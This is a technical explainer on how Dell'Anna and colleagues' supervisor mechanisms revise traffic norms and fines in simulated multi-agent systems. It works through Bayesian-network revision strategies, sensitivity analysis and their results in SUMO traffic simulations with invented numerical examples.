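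A strategy such as pureBN or stateBased, described below, then uses the diagnosis and the network's other probabilities to suggest a type of revision for some or all of the norms. The supervisor looks for a permitted set of norms that fits the suggestions, preferring the set that needs the fewest revisions. For example, changing static navigation and adaptive lights to adaptive navigation and priority signs takes two revisions, one for each norm. The council enforces the new set in the problematic context, leaves the other contexts as they were, and collects data for the next round.

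### Why the search ends, and how long it can take

Ordinary hill climbing compares the current solution with its neighbours, moves to a better one, and stops when no neighbour is better, so it can get stuck on a poor solution whose neighbours are no better. The supervisor learns how good a configuration is only by enforcing it, so it cannot compare neighbours before moving. It moves to a promising neighbour and may make things worse for a while.

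The supervisor also has a different stopping rule. It continues until a configuration reaches the threshold, regardless of how neighbouring configurations compare. If no untried configuration fits the suggestions, it picks an untried one at random, which lets it escape a region where every small change fails.

Dell'Anna and colleagues say that the supervisor's random draw will eventually reach an acceptable configuration, if one exists, because it never repeats a configuration.

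The guarantee depends on the agents' behavior staying the same. A configuration that failed in spring might work in autumn, once drivers have changed their habits, but the supervisor has already ruled it out. The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates. If the threshold is 95% and a configuration's true probability of success is 95.5%, a slightly unlucky run of data will make the supervisor reject it permanently.

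The guarantee sets no useful limit on the time required. With twelve possible sets of norms for each of four contexts, there are 12⁴, or 20,736, configurations, and trying each for a week would take almost 400 years. A council that tried them in alphabetical order would also reach every configuration eventually, so any advantage in speed has to come from the suggestions.

### Four kinds of revision

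The supervisor can suggest relaxing a norm so that it forbids less, strengthening it so that it forbids more, altering its content in any other way, or disabling it. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe relaxation as a "soft" kind of disabling, because both allow more behaviour.

A council can also relax, strengthen or alter a whole set of norms. If the council requires adaptive traffic lights and then requires cars to use the adaptive navigation service as well, it strengthens the set. If it then replaces the adaptive service with the static one, it alters the set. As Dell'Anna and colleagues noted in 2017, a revision that relaxes some norms and strengthens others can relax, strengthen or alter the set as a whole. To tell which, the designer has to compare all the behaviour that the old and new sets forbid.

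The city's menu is too coarse for some of these distinctions because it has no milder or stricter versions of individual norms. The council can relax a norm only by disabling it, and can strengthen a set of norms only by adding another.

The 2019 version offers more choice because its requirements have sub-requirements. Relaxing a requirement there means keeping it but dropping some of its sub-requirements. For example, the council can still require drivers to respect the rules at junctions but stop requiring smart junctions to display traffic lights on their panels. Cars then follow the default rule of giving way to the right.

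### The pureBN strategy

The pureBN strategy considers each norm in the most problematic context and asks up to three questions:

1. Is success more likely when the norm is disabled than when it is active? If so, the norm is harmful, and the suggestion is to disable or relax it.
2. If the norm is not harmful, is success more likely when agents violate it than when they obey it? If so, the suggestion is to relax it, which makes some of the useful violations legal.
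3. If obedience is better, did agents violate the norm in the likeliest explanation of the failure? If so, the suggestion is to strengthen or alter it. If they obeyed it, the suggestion is to leave it alone or strengthen it, because it may not be the cause of the problem or may not be strict enough.

Suppose the council requires self-driving cars to follow the adaptive navigation service, and the acceptance threshold is 90%. Cars follow the suggested routes on 80% of trips, as in the 2018 simulation, but the other figures here are invented. The probability of success is 70% when cars follow the routes, 45% when they do not, and 48% when the council disables the norm.

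With the norm active, the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65. This is more than 0.48, so the norm is not harmful. Success is also more likely when cars obey the norm (70%) than when they violate it (45%). The probability of failure is 0.35, of which 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 comes with obedience and 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 with violation. Cars therefore obeyed the norm in 69% of failures, and the pureBN suggestion is to leave the norm alone or strengthen it. Changing one assumption at a time leads to the other suggestions.

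| Change to the example | What pureBN finds | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better obeyed, and obeyed in 69% of failures | Leave alone or strengthen |
| Cars follow the routes on only 40% of trips | Better obeyed, but violated in 73% of failures | Strengthen or alter |
| Success is 45% with obedience and 70% with violation | Better violated | Relax |
| Success is 75% when the norm is disabled | Harmful | Disable or relax |

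The third question is about what is common in failures, which may not be what causes them. In the original example, obedience is so common that cars would have obeyed the norm in most failures even if every violation had led to failure. The resulting advice makes some sense there, since perfect obedience would raise the probability of success only to 70%, well below the threshold. But a norm whose violations do serious damage can get the same advice.

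When there are several norms, the supervisor first finds which combination of active and disabled norms gives the highest probability of success, and then which of the active norms agents should obey or violate. A norm can therefore count as harmful in one combination and useful in another. If no norms are active in the context, or the supervisor has already tried every set of norms there, pureBN performs only the first step and returns the set with the highest probability of success according to the network.

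The first question is hard to answer early on. If the council has always enforced a norm in some context, the log has no records of what happens there without it, so the network's answer comes from its prior guess. The supervisor gets evidence only after it disables the norm. With enough data, the answer can be informative. In 2019, for example, Dell'Anna and colleagues found that adaptive navigation was harmful on normal nights, because the service sends some cars to explore other routes even when the roads are clear.

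The other two questions make sense only if agents sometimes violate norms. With fully regimented norms, pureBN could learn only whether to keep or disable each one. In a 2019 paper on sanctions, Dell'Anna and colleagues called the 2018 study's assumption of regimentation "simplistic".

### The stateBased strategy

The stateBased strategy first assesses the system as a whole. It calculates the average rate at which agents satisfy the active norms in the most problematic context, compares that rate with a second threshold that the designer sets, and checks how well the system achieves its objectives.

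Like pureBN, it first queries the network for which norms should be active. If the result includes disabling a norm, it suggests that change and stops. Otherwise, it classifies the system into one of four states.

| State | Norms satisfied enough? | Objectives achieved enough? | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | Relax norms that are better violated but that agents obeyed in the likeliest explanation of failure. If there are none, strengthen or alter all active norms. |
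| B | no | no | Relax norms that are better violated. Strengthen or alter norms that are better obeyed but that agents violated in the likeliest explanation. |
| C | no | yes | Relax norms that are better violated and that agents violated in the likeliest explanation. If there are none, strengthen or alter norms that agents violated but that are better obeyed. |
| D | yes | yes | No revision |

State D is the target. In state A, agents mostly follow the norms but the system still fails, so the norms may be at fault. In state C, the system succeeds despite widespread violations, so the strategy is meant to fit the norms to the behaviour that already works.

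Suppose the designer wants agents to satisfy the norms at least 75% of the time. In the navigation example, cars obey on 80% of trips but the system falls short of its objectives, so it is in state A. Obeying the norm works better than violating it, so there is no reason to relax it. stateBased therefore suggests strengthening or altering the norm, and the council could switch to the static service. For the same data, pureBN suggested leaving the norm alone or strengthening it. If cars obeyed on only 40% of trips, the system would be in state B, and both strategies would suggest strengthening or altering the norm.

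State C may never matter. The supervisor revises norms only when the overall probability of success is below the acceptance threshold, and the probability in the worst context cannot be higher than the average. If stateBased measures achievement in the same way, the objectives always fall short when stateBased runs, so only states A and B occur. State C is possible under a looser measure, such as the average success rate of the separate objectives. For example, two objectives that each hold on 90% of days average 90%, but both may hold on only 80% of days.

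### Monitoring, objectives and changing agents

Both strategies assume that the monitor records every instance of obedience and violation correctly. Random errors do limited harm. If the monitor got 20% of the navigation records wrong at random, the probability of success would appear to be about 69% with obedience and 58% with violation, instead of 70% and 45%, so obedience would still look better. When Dell'Anna and colleagues introduced random errors at this rate in 2019, the search hardly changed, though they warn that the uniform spread of the errors may have helped. Cameras that missed violations mainly in heavy jams would be more dangerous, because they would log those violations as obedience and make obedience look like a cause of jams.

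The supervisor also records each objective only as met or missed. In the city, the travel-time objective is met if trips take, on average, less than 2.5 times as long as they would in ideal conditions. A revision that cuts this average from 5 times to 2.6 times helps drivers greatly, but the supervisor records the objective as missed both before and after. It may then abandon a configuration that nearly met the objective.

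The assumption that agents do not change matters because the network pools old and new records. Suppose 1,000 records give a success rate of 70%, and then drivers change so that the true rate falls to 40%. After 200 new records, the network's estimate will still be about 65%. Dell'Anna notes that new norms can themselves change what people prefer, so the supervisor's revisions may help make its data outdated. For populations whose preferences shift quickly, Dell'Anna suggests dynamic Bayesian networks, which model change over time.

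### When correlation misleads the supervisor

The 2019 paper's introduction says the network captures "causal relationships", but its description of the method refers to correlations, which is more accurate. The log records how often the system succeeds when agents happen to obey a norm. To choose a revision, the supervisor needs an estimate of how often the system would succeed if the revision made more agents obey. These rates can differ when a factor outside the network affects both obedience and success.

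Suppose the ring-road council records traffic as low or high, but "high" covers both busy and packed roads. On a packed road, most drivers cannot speed, and the objectives are usually missed. The figures are invented, with 1,000 records for each condition.

| Condition | Drivers who obey | Success with obedience | Success with violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Packed | 90% | 20% | 10% |
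| Both together, as logged | 70% | 41% | 60% |

Obeying the speed limit raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points on both busy and packed roads. But in the combined data, the success rate is 19 points higher for drivers who break the limit, because drivers obey mostly on packed roads, where success is less likely. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With either strategy, the supervisor would conclude that the norm is better violated, and could relax it. If all drivers then broke the limit, the success rate would be 40%, compared with 50% if they all obeyed.

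If the council knew that the difference between busy and packed roads mattered, it could fix the problem by recording them as separate contexts. But more contexts would mean more configurations to search and larger tables to fill. Other hidden causes are harder to measure. For example, cautious drivers may both obey the speed limit and brake gently, and the gentle braking may be what prevents jams. Forcing impatient drivers to obey the limit would not make them brake gently.

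Meeting or missing an objective can also affect whether agents obey a norm. A car stuck in a jam cannot break the speed limit, so obedience will be associated with halted cars in the log. The network has no arrows from objectives to norms, so it can represent this association only as an effect of the norm or of the context.

Even when the direction is right, the size of the effect may be wrong. The city logs navigation for each trip but evaluates travel time over a whole day or week. Suppose 90% of 1,000 trips follow the rules on a day when traffic flows well, and 80% of 1,000 do on a day when it does not. Then 900 of the 1,700 trips that follow the rules (53%) fall on the good day, as do 100 of the 300 that break them (33%). If traffic flows well whenever at least 85% of trips follow the rules, full obedience would succeed every day, but the network would put the probability of success at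 53%.

The supervisor has some protection against such errors because it tests each suggestion by enforcing it. Comparing periods when a norm is active with periods when it is disabled is also more reliable than comparing obedience with violation, because the institution decides when a norm is active, though other conditions may differ between the periods. A misleading correlation therefore need not lead the supervisor to accept a bad configuration, but it does waste trials. A supervisor that keeps acting on the same misleading correlation can take longer than one that chooses at random.

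## Six strategies for revising sanctions

A supervisor that revises fines must decide, for each norm, whether violations should rise or fall, and by how much. In the 2021 thesis, Dell'Anna calls these the direction and the intensity of a revision. In the 2020 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues propose six strategies. Naive synergy, combined synergy, Synergy+MLE and State-based give only a direction, while naive sensitivity analysis and n-CPT sensitivity analysis also give an intensity.

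Each strategy uses the probabilities that the Norm Bayesian Network has learned for the most problematic context and produces one recommendation per norm, such as less speeding and more tailgating. A separate procedure, Algorithm 1, then picks the new fines by comparing these recommendations with the violation bound, which is the share of agents with a reason to violate a norm at a given sanction.

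An invented example shows how the strategies differ. The ring road has heavy traffic and an obstacle. Half the drivers break the speed limit, and 30% tailgate. The acceptance threshold is 0.8, and success means that both objectives hold.

| Speed limit | Safe distance | Chance of success | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| obeyed | obeyed | 0.9 | 35% |
| obeyed | violated | 0.6 | 15% |
| violated | obeyed | 0.5 | 35% |
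| violated | violated | 0.4 | 15% |

The last column follows from the network's assumption that norms are independent once the context is known. Weighting each chance by its share gives a 0.64 overall chance of success, so the council has to change something.

### Comparing obedience with violation

Naive synergy takes one norm at a time and compares

P(success | norm obeyed, *c*) with P(success | norm violated, *c*)

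where *c* is the context. If obedience gives the higher probability, the norm has a positive synergy with the objectives, and the strategy recommends fewer violations. If violation does, the synergy is negative and it recommends more. Both probabilities average over what drivers currently do about the other norm. Since 70% of drivers keep a safe distance, the figures for the speed limit are:

- obeyed: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81
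- violated: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47

For the safe distance they are 0.70 and 0.50. Naive synergy therefore recommends less speeding and less tailgating.

Combined synergy ignores how often each combination occurs. It finds the combination **n** of obeyed and violated norms that maximises

P(success | **n**, *c*)

and recommends moving every norm towards its value in that combination. In the example, the best combination is full obedience, at 0.9, so combined synergy gives the same advice as naive synergy.

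The two rules can also contradict each other. For example, the chances of success for the four combinations, in the same order, could be 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, with half the drivers speeding and 20% tailgating. This might happen if traffic flows well when drivers either speed or tailgate but don't do both, and badly when they do neither.

| | Chance of success if obeyed | Chance of success if violated | Naive synergy | Combined synergy |
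|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.58 | 0.68 | more violations | fewer violations |
| Safe distance | 0.65 | 0.55 | fewer violations | more violations |

Combined synergy picks the 0.9 combination, in which drivers respect the speed limit and tailgate. (One sentence in the 2020 paper swaps the advice for such a case, but the definition is unambiguous.) Naive synergy gives the opposite advice on both norms because most drivers currently keep their distance, and speeding helps among those drivers.

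Naive synergy gives better results after a small change in behavior, but combined synergy gives better results once drivers follow the advice completely. The current chance of success is 0.63. If speeding rises by ten percentage points and tailgating falls by ten, as naive synergy recommends, the chance rises to 0.66. The opposite changes, which combined synergy recommends, lower it to 0.62. If drivers follow the advice completely, however, naive synergy leads to 0.80 and combined synergy to 0.90. With a threshold of 0.85, only combined synergy leads to an acceptable configuration, though the chance of success may fall before reaching that level.

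Dell'Anna and colleagues similarly argue that naive synergy fits the data the monitor has collected so far, while combined synergy avoids a bias towards violation rates that the revision is about to change. However, combined synergy gives a rare combination the same weight as a common one. In the second example, the winning combination accounts for only 10% of the records, and with several norms the winner might account for almost none.

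With a single norm, the two rules are identical. Dell'Anna and colleagues used this simpler version in 2019. To keep the rules stable, they moved to the closest untried sanction that they expected to change violations in the right direction.

### Calculating how much to change

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a network's conclusions change when someone changes one of its probabilities. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) illustrates it with a network for predicting pregnancy from three tests. Given a positive blood test and a negative urine test, the probability of pregnancy is 90%, but the user wants these results to give 95%. One solution is a blood test with a false-positive rate of at most 5%, instead of 10%. Another is to reduce that rate to 5.8% and the false-negative rate from 30% to 19.1%.

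The 2020 strategies apply the technique to violation rates. Let *v*₁ be the share of drivers who speed and *v*₂ the share who tailgate. The derivative of the chance of success with respect to *v*₁ is

∂P(success | *c*) / ∂*v*₁ = P(success | N₁ violated, *c*) − P(success | N₁ obeyed, *c*)

where N₁ is the speed limit. In the first example this is 0.47 − 0.81 = −0.34, so each additional percentage point of speeding lowers the chance of success by about a third of a point. For tailgating, the derivative is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. These are the same probabilities that naive synergy compares. Naive synergy uses only the sign of the difference, and naive sensitivity analysis uses its size as well, so the two always agree on direction.

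Naive sensitivity analysis then finds the change Δ in each violation rate that would reach the threshold *t* if nothing else changed:

P(success | *c*) + (derivative × Δ) ≥ *t*

The papers call this change the required revision strength. In the example, the chance of success must rise by 0.16, so the changes are 0.16 / −0.34 = −0.47 for speeding and 0.16 / −0.20 = −0.80 for tailgating. The first would cut speeding from 50% to 3%. The second is impossible, because only 30% of drivers tailgate. Even if they all stopped, the chance of success would rise only to 0.70.

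This method recommends the largest changes for the norms that matter least. If a norm's derivative were −0.02, the formula would give a cut of 800 percentage points. The strategy also calculates each change as if the other violation rates will stay the same, but then recommends all the changes together. In the example, cutting speeding to 3% and ending tailgating would give a chance of success of 0.89, well above what the council needs. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but suggest that the advice may hold up better if the other violation rates change unexpectedly.

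The n-CPT version treats all the norms jointly. A CPT is a conditional probability table, and the name refers to changing the tables of all *n* norms at once. With two norms, the condition becomes

P(success | *c*) + *d*₁Δ₁ + *d*₂Δ₂ + *d*₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ ≥ *t*

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the derivatives above, and *d*₁₂ is the second derivative, or cross term:

*d*₁₂ = P(success | both violated, *c*) + P(success | both obeyed, *c*) − P(success | only N₁ violated, *c*) − P(success | only N₂ violated, *c*)

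Here that is 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2. The cross term is positive, so reducing both kinds of violation achieves slightly more than the sum of the separate effects. Cutting speeding by 0.4 and tailgating by 0.1 is enough:

0.64 + 0.136 + 0.020 + 0.008 = 0.804

In the second example, the cross term is −1.0, while the first derivatives are only +0.10 and −0.10. With a threshold of 0.8, naive sensitivity analysis gives required changes of +1.7 and −1.7, which is impossible because no violation rate can change by more than 1. The joint condition does have solutions, such as every driver speeding and none tailgating, or nobody speeding and three quarters tailgating.

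### Choosing among joint solutions

Many pairs of changes satisfy the joint condition, so the strategy needs a way to choose one. The 2020 paper treats this as an optimisation problem, but its printed formula minimises the predicted chance of success, subject to that chance being at least *t*. Every pair that gives a chance of exactly *t* is then equally good. The intention is presumably to minimise the changes themselves, as the accompanying text describes, though it doesn't define "minimum" for several changes at once. The printed problem also lets the changes be any real numbers, so it allows a rate of 0.3 to be cut by 0.8.

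Chan and Darwiche choose the solution that disturbs the network least. They measure disturbance by the change in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale, a cut from 3% to 1% is a much bigger disturbance than a cut from 50% to 48%. Each of the following pairs would bring the first example to 0.8.

| Change in speeding | Change in tailgating | Total change in log-odds |
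|---|---|---|
| −0.47 | 0 | 3.50 |
| −0.40 | −0.09 | 2.65 |
| −0.37 | −0.12 | 2.60 |
| −0.30 | −0.22 | 3.02 |
| −0.25 | −0.30 | infinite |

The least disturbing choice is close to the third row, where 13% of drivers speed and 18% tailgate. The last row ends tailgating, which counts as an infinite change under this measure. The measure therefore suits a council that doubts it can ever stop the last few offenders, but it describes changes in probabilities and leaves out what a fine costs drivers.

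The work in the joint calculation grows exponentially with the number of norms. For n norms, it needs a derivative for each norm, each pair, each group of three and so on, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 for ten norms. Chan and Darwiche warn that each additional table multiplies the work by its size, so in practice their method can handle only a few tables together.

Both sensitivity strategies also rely on the network's estimate of how violations affect success. If the other rates stay fixed, that estimate is linear in each violation rate, so it can never show that 12% of drivers speeding is better than both 0% and 40%. Yet the 2019 simulations included contexts where success required a violation rate within a narrow range. The supervisor can still find such a range by trying fines, but the network's derivatives will not reliably guide the search.

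The pregnancy example also differs in practice, because a hospital that needs a lower false-positive rate can buy a better test, while a council can change the violation rate only indirectly, by setting a fine and waiting for drivers to respond.

### Adding an explanation for the failure

Synergy+MLE and State-based adapt pureBN and stateBased, two strategies that Dell'Anna and colleagues introduced in 2018 for switching norms on and off. The adapted versions use combined synergy to label each norm as better obeyed or better violated, and still use the most likely explanation (MLE) of the failure.

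In the first example, the probability of failure is 0.36. The most likely explanation is that drivers violate the speed limit but obey the distance norm. This combination accounts for 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 of the 0.36, or 49%, more than any other.

Synergy+MLE applies pureBN's rules to violation rates. It recommends more violations where pureBN would relax a norm, and fewer where pureBN would strengthen or alter it. In the example, it recommends reducing speeding and either reducing tailgating or leaving it unchanged. Synergy+MLE thus differs from combined synergy only in letting the supervisor leave some norms as they are. Unlike pureBN, it never recommends disabling a harmful norm, because the 2020 supervisor keeps every norm active. But a recommendation for more violations can lead to a fine of 0, which has the same effect.

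The State-based strategy uses the same four system states as stateBased. In the example, average obedience is 60%. If the council wants 75%, obedience and success are both too low (state B), so the advice is to reduce speeding. Tailgating should stay unchanged because drivers kept their distance in the most likely explanation.

If the council were content with 50% obedience, drivers would be obeying enough but the system would still be failing (state A). The system does no better when drivers violate either norm, so the advice would be to do nothing or to reduce violations generally. Dell'Anna and colleagues comment that the designer has probably overlooked some aspect of the system here, and new fines may not fix that.

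The rules for state C (success despite low obedience) never apply here because the 2020 paper measures success against the same acceptance threshold that triggers a revision.

The State-based strategy may revise only a few norms at each step, which could matter to an institution with dozens of them. The table lists the advice from all six strategies for both examples, with a success threshold of 0.8 and an obedience threshold of 75%. The n-CPT entries show one of several possible solutions.

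| Strategy | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive synergy | less speeding, less tailgating | more speeding, less tailgating |
| Combined synergy | less speeding, less tailgating | less speeding, more tailgating |
| Naive sensitivity | speeding −0.47, tailgating −0.80 | speeding +1.7, tailgating −1.7 |
| n-CPT sensitivity | speeding −0.40, tailgating −0.10 | speeding −0.50, tailgating +0.55 |
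| Synergy+MLE | less speeding, tailgating the same or less | speeding the same or less, more tailgating |
| State-based | less speeding, tailgating the same | speeding the same, more tailgating |

### From advice to new fines

Algorithm 1 uses the violation bound as a cautious forecast of what new fines will do. For each set of fines it considers, it calculates the applied revision strength of each norm:

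applied revision strength = violation bound at the new fines − current violation rate

The result has to be negative if the advice is to reduce violations and positive if the advice is to increase them. If the strategy also gives an amount, the result should be close to it. After the institution enforces the new fines, the supervisor can compare this forecast with the actual revision strength, which is the observed change in the violation rate.

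The search starts from the current fines and moves outwards. It first considers changes of one unit, then two, and so on:

1. For a norm whose violations should fall, it keeps the fine or raises it by the current step. Proposition 3, which says that raising one fine never raises any norm's bound if preferences are consistent, is what allows it to skip lower fines.
2. For a norm whose violations should rise, it keeps the fine, lowers it or raises it. Raising a fine looks odd here, but the current violation rate may be so far below the bound that even a higher fine has a bound above it.
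3. For a norm that the strategy leaves alone, it keeps the fine or raises it.
4. It goes through all combinations of these options, skips any set of fines that the institution has already tried in this context, and returns the first that satisfies the advice.

Suppose both fines are currently 1 and the population is an even mix of the four driver types in the 2020 simulations. One type will pay up to 2 per violation, one will pay up to 1, and two will pay nothing. For either norm, the bound is 100% at a fine of 0, 50% at 1, 25% at 2 and 0% at 3. In the first example, naive synergy recommends bringing speeding below 50% and tailgating below 30%. A step of one unit gives three new sets of fines.

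| Fine for speeding | Fine for tailgating | Bound for speeding | Bound for tailgating | Satisfies the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% | no, speeding might stay at 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | no, tailgating might rise |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 25% | yes |

The council would raise both fines to 2. If violations then matched the bounds exactly, the network's predicted chance of success would be 0.74. That is still too low, so another revision would probably follow.

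State-based leads to the same fines, even though its recommendation is to leave the tailgating violation rate at its current 30%. In their experiments, Dell'Anna and colleagues counted a bound as no change if it was up to 10 percentage points below the current rate. The bound at the existing fine is 50%, which is too high. A fine of 2 has a bound of 25%, which qualifies, so the rule, read literally, makes the council raise the fine to keep behaviour the same.

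The search uses the same step for every fine it changes, so it cannot reach some sets of fines directly. The n-CPT advice was to cut speeding by 0.40 and tailgating by 0.10. Fines of 3 for speeding and 2 for tailgating would fit best, with applied strengths of −0.50 and −0.05. Starting from fines of 1 and 1, the supervisor would have to raise the speeding fine by two units and the tailgating fine by one, which it could do only over two revisions or by chance.

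A short list of fines offers only a few bounds, so fines can rarely match a recommended amount exactly. Dell'Anna and colleagues wrote in 2019 that having few sanctions therefore puts the sensitivity strategy at a disadvantage. When recommendations included amounts, the 2020 algorithm required a new set of fines to satisfy at least 80% of the recommendations, and it kept track of the best set so far. If the rule simply counts recommendations, it allows two failures among ten norms but none among two. The 2020 paper does not define how close a fine must be to the recommended amount to satisfy a recommendation.

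If no untried set satisfies the advice, the algorithm returns the current fines, and the supervisor picks an untried set at random. The search is fairly quick because it involves only arithmetic and no trials on the road. Ten norms and a largest budget of 2 give 1,048,576 possible sets. Algorithm 1 considers at most 2 × 3¹⁰, or 118,098, of them, and only 2,048 if the advice is to reduce every kind of violation.

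If preferences are not consistent, the institution can still use the procedure, but without the guarantee of Proposition 3.

### Why a loose bound causes overshooting

If the actual violation rate is far below the bound, the algorithm rejects moderate fines that would have worked. In the 2020 paper's illustration, the supervisor therefore goes from no fine to a fine of 4 when 2 would have been enough.

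Getting back to a fine of 2 takes time because the search will try 3 first, even if the next recommendation is for more violations. While the fine is high enough to deter everyone, the monitor records no new violations, so the supervisor has to rely on old records to estimate whether violations help.

The composition of the population affects how often this happens. In one simulated population, three quarters of the drivers will pay up to 2 for each violation. The bound on speeding is 100% with no fine, about 83% at a fine of 1, 75% at 2 and 0% at 3. Suppose traffic is so dense that only 40% of drivers manage to speed at a fine of 1. Any recommendation to reduce speeding then leads to a fine of 3 and full obedience. Specifying a cut of 20 percentage points does not change this, because a fine of 2 appears to raise speeding by 35 points and a fine of 3 appears to cut it by 40, which is closer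 to the target.

Recommendations to increase violations have the reverse problem, because a loose bound makes them too easy to satisfy. In the second example, combined synergy recommends less speeding and more tailgating. With the even mix of drivers and both fines at 1, the algorithm raises the speeding fine to 2 and leaves the tailgating fine unchanged. The bound for tailgating is 50%, which is above the current rate of 20%, so the check counts the revision as increasing tailgating, even though the unchanged fine gives drivers no new reason to tailgate.

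The printed pseudo-code also appears to contain a slip. Its largest step equals the largest budget, but the highest useful fine is one unit more than that. The paper's illustration goes from no fine to the highest fine in a single revision, which the pseudo-code could therefore never do.

### Proposed extensions

All six strategies consider every norm, and most may recommend changing all of them at once. Each change may require drivers to learn new rules or the council to replace signs, so the supervisor could revise only the most important norms. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose measuring a norm's importance by the derivative used in the sensitivity strategies. In the first example, the speed limit ranks first, with a derivative of −0.34 compared with −0.20.

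This ranking treats norms separately, so it can miss strong interactions. In the second example, both derivatives are only 0.10 in size, yet changing the two norms together can raise the chance of success from 0.63 to 0.90. The paper therefore suggests also looking for pairs with an additive synergy, meaning that

P(success | both obeyed) + P(success | both violated) ≥ P(success | only N₁ violated) + P(success | only N₂ violated)

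This is equivalent to the cross term not being negative. If an important norm has an additive synergy with another norm, the supervisor would consider revising both. This rule would cover the first example but not the second, where the cross term is large and negative, so the size of the interaction seems a better guide than its sign.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that when two norms have a product synergy, revising one is enough to affect the other. A product synergy multiplies the probabilities in each pair instead of adding them. It describes how, once the outcome is known, learning that drivers obeyed one norm changes the probability that they obeyed the other. But this link may exist only in the reasoning of someone who knows the outcome. For example, if a jam has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less likely, but removing one does not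 create the other.

The shortcut is sounder when two norms conflict, meaning that a driver who obeys one cannot obey the other, because a fine that pushes drivers towards the first norm then pushes them away from the second. The 2020 framework assumes that norms do not conflict, though the paper argues that the framework could handle conflicts if agents' preferences already take them into account.

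Another extension would widen the neighbourhood, which is the set of configurations that the supervisor considers moving to next. It now contains only the set of fines that best satisfies the advice. A wider neighbourhood would include sets that almost satisfy it, as in ordinary hill climbing. That might reduce the number of random draws, because the supervisor would have more candidates when no set satisfies the advice. The designer would need to define "almost" by choosing among several reasonable measures of the distance between advice and fines. Dell'Anna and colleagues kept the neighbourhood small partly to test the quality of the advice without additional settings to adjust.

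The remaining proposals deal with uncertain preferences. When the institution does not know what some agents want, it could assume they would always prefer to violate the norm. Suppose it has no information about 20% of the drivers in an otherwise even mix, and assumes they would pay any fine. The bounds of 100%, 50%, 25% and 0% become 100%, 60%, 40% and 20%. These are still upper limits, but they are looser, so overshooting becomes more likely. The institution could tighten them as it observes actual violations.

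If some of the information is wrong, violations may exceed the calculated figure, so it is no longer a bound. The paper suggests treating it as a prediction and using Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the lowest or highest value of an unknown function when only a few tests are practical. These methods estimate the function and the uncertainty of that estimate, and update both after every test. They choose the next test by weighing the expected result against how much information the test could provide. For the council, each test would be a set of fines, and the function would be the chance of meeting the objectives. This approach would suit a problem in which real drivers have to live with every trial, but the 2020 paper neither develops nor tests it.

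## Comparing the strategies in traffic simulations

The Utrecht group tested its supervisors in four simulation studies published between 2018 and 2020. In two, a city council switches norms on and off, and in the other two, the council revises fines on the ring road. All four use the traffic simulator SUMO and measure how many revisions a strategy needs before it reaches an acceptable configuration.

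The group first reduced each problem to a list of configurations short enough to simulate in full, 84 for the city and 256 for the ring road. It therefore knew, though the supervisor did not, how often every configuration met the objectives and how many reached the acceptance threshold. Each strategy started once from every configuration on the list, and the papers report the average number of steps. A search that starts at an acceptable configuration counts as zero steps.

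### Blind drawing as a yardstick

The 2018 and 2019 studies compare the supervisor's strategies with three "uninformed" searches, which do not use the data on norms and move to nearby configurations. One considers every configuration within a fixed number of changes from the current one, and the other two consider the 10 or the 20 nearest. These searches are weak baselines if good configurations are not close to one another.

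A council with no information could also write each configuration on a slip of paper and draw slips from a hat. If *K* of the *N* configurations are acceptable, it draws on average

(*N* − *K*) / (*K* + 1)

wrong ones before the first acceptable one. This is one less than the average number of tests for a random search, because it leaves out the successful test. None of the four studies reports this average, so every figure for blind drawing below comes from the formula and not from the papers.

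Each wrong draw leads to one revision, so the result is comparable with the papers' step counts. The comparison slightly disadvantages the 2018 and 2019 strategies, because their counts include returns to configurations the supervisor had already tried. For example, one search in the 2018 study averaged 88.5 steps through a list of 84 configurations.

### Switching norms in a city

In their 2018 study, Dell'Anna and colleagues used a model of the German town of Eichstätt, with 450 streets and 1,200 intersections. The model has 600 cars by day and 300 by night, and extreme weather lowers the maximum speed on every street by 25%. A day is a success if trips take less than 2.5 times the ideal time on average and fewer than four accidents occur. Only 10% of the cars are self-driving, so a navigation norm applies to about 60 cars by day.

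The researchers tested 84 of the 20,736 possible configurations. They picked three sets of norms for each of the four contexts, which gives 3⁴ = 81 configurations, and then added three that differed more from the rest. Two of these additions performed best of the 84. The researchers set three thresholds after seeing how the 84 configurations performed. The table gives the average number of steps, and each row includes the fastest of the three uninformed searches.

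| Threshold | Acceptable (of 84) | Blind drawing | Best uninformed search | pureBN | stateBased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 27.3 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 79.7 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 8.4 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

At the lowest threshold, stateBased did as well as any method could. Its average of 0.82 steps over 84 starts comes to 69 steps, and 69 of the starts were unacceptable, so each of those took exactly one revision. At the middle threshold, stateBased still beat blind drawing, but pureBN fell behind it. At the highest threshold, both took more than twice as many steps as blind drawing. The paper reports large gains over the uninformed searches at the two lower thresholds, 88% at the lowest and 62% at the middle, averaged over its two strategies. Most of the gain at the middle threshold disappears against blind drawing, because the uninformed searches take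 about twice as many steps as blind drawing does.

The thresholds are also low. The two best configurations met both objectives only 54% of the time. If the council had required 95%, the paper's own example of a threshold, every strategy would have tried every configuration and then returned to one of these two.

The group repeated the test in 2019 with the more detailed tree of requirements for the same kind of city, again with 84 configurations. This time it also reported the share of configurations that each strategy explored. Each configuration counts once, however often the supervisor returns to it, which makes the comparison fairer.

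| Threshold | Acceptable (of 84) | Blind drawing | Best uninformed search | pureBN | stateBased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 25% | 68% | 49% | 42% |
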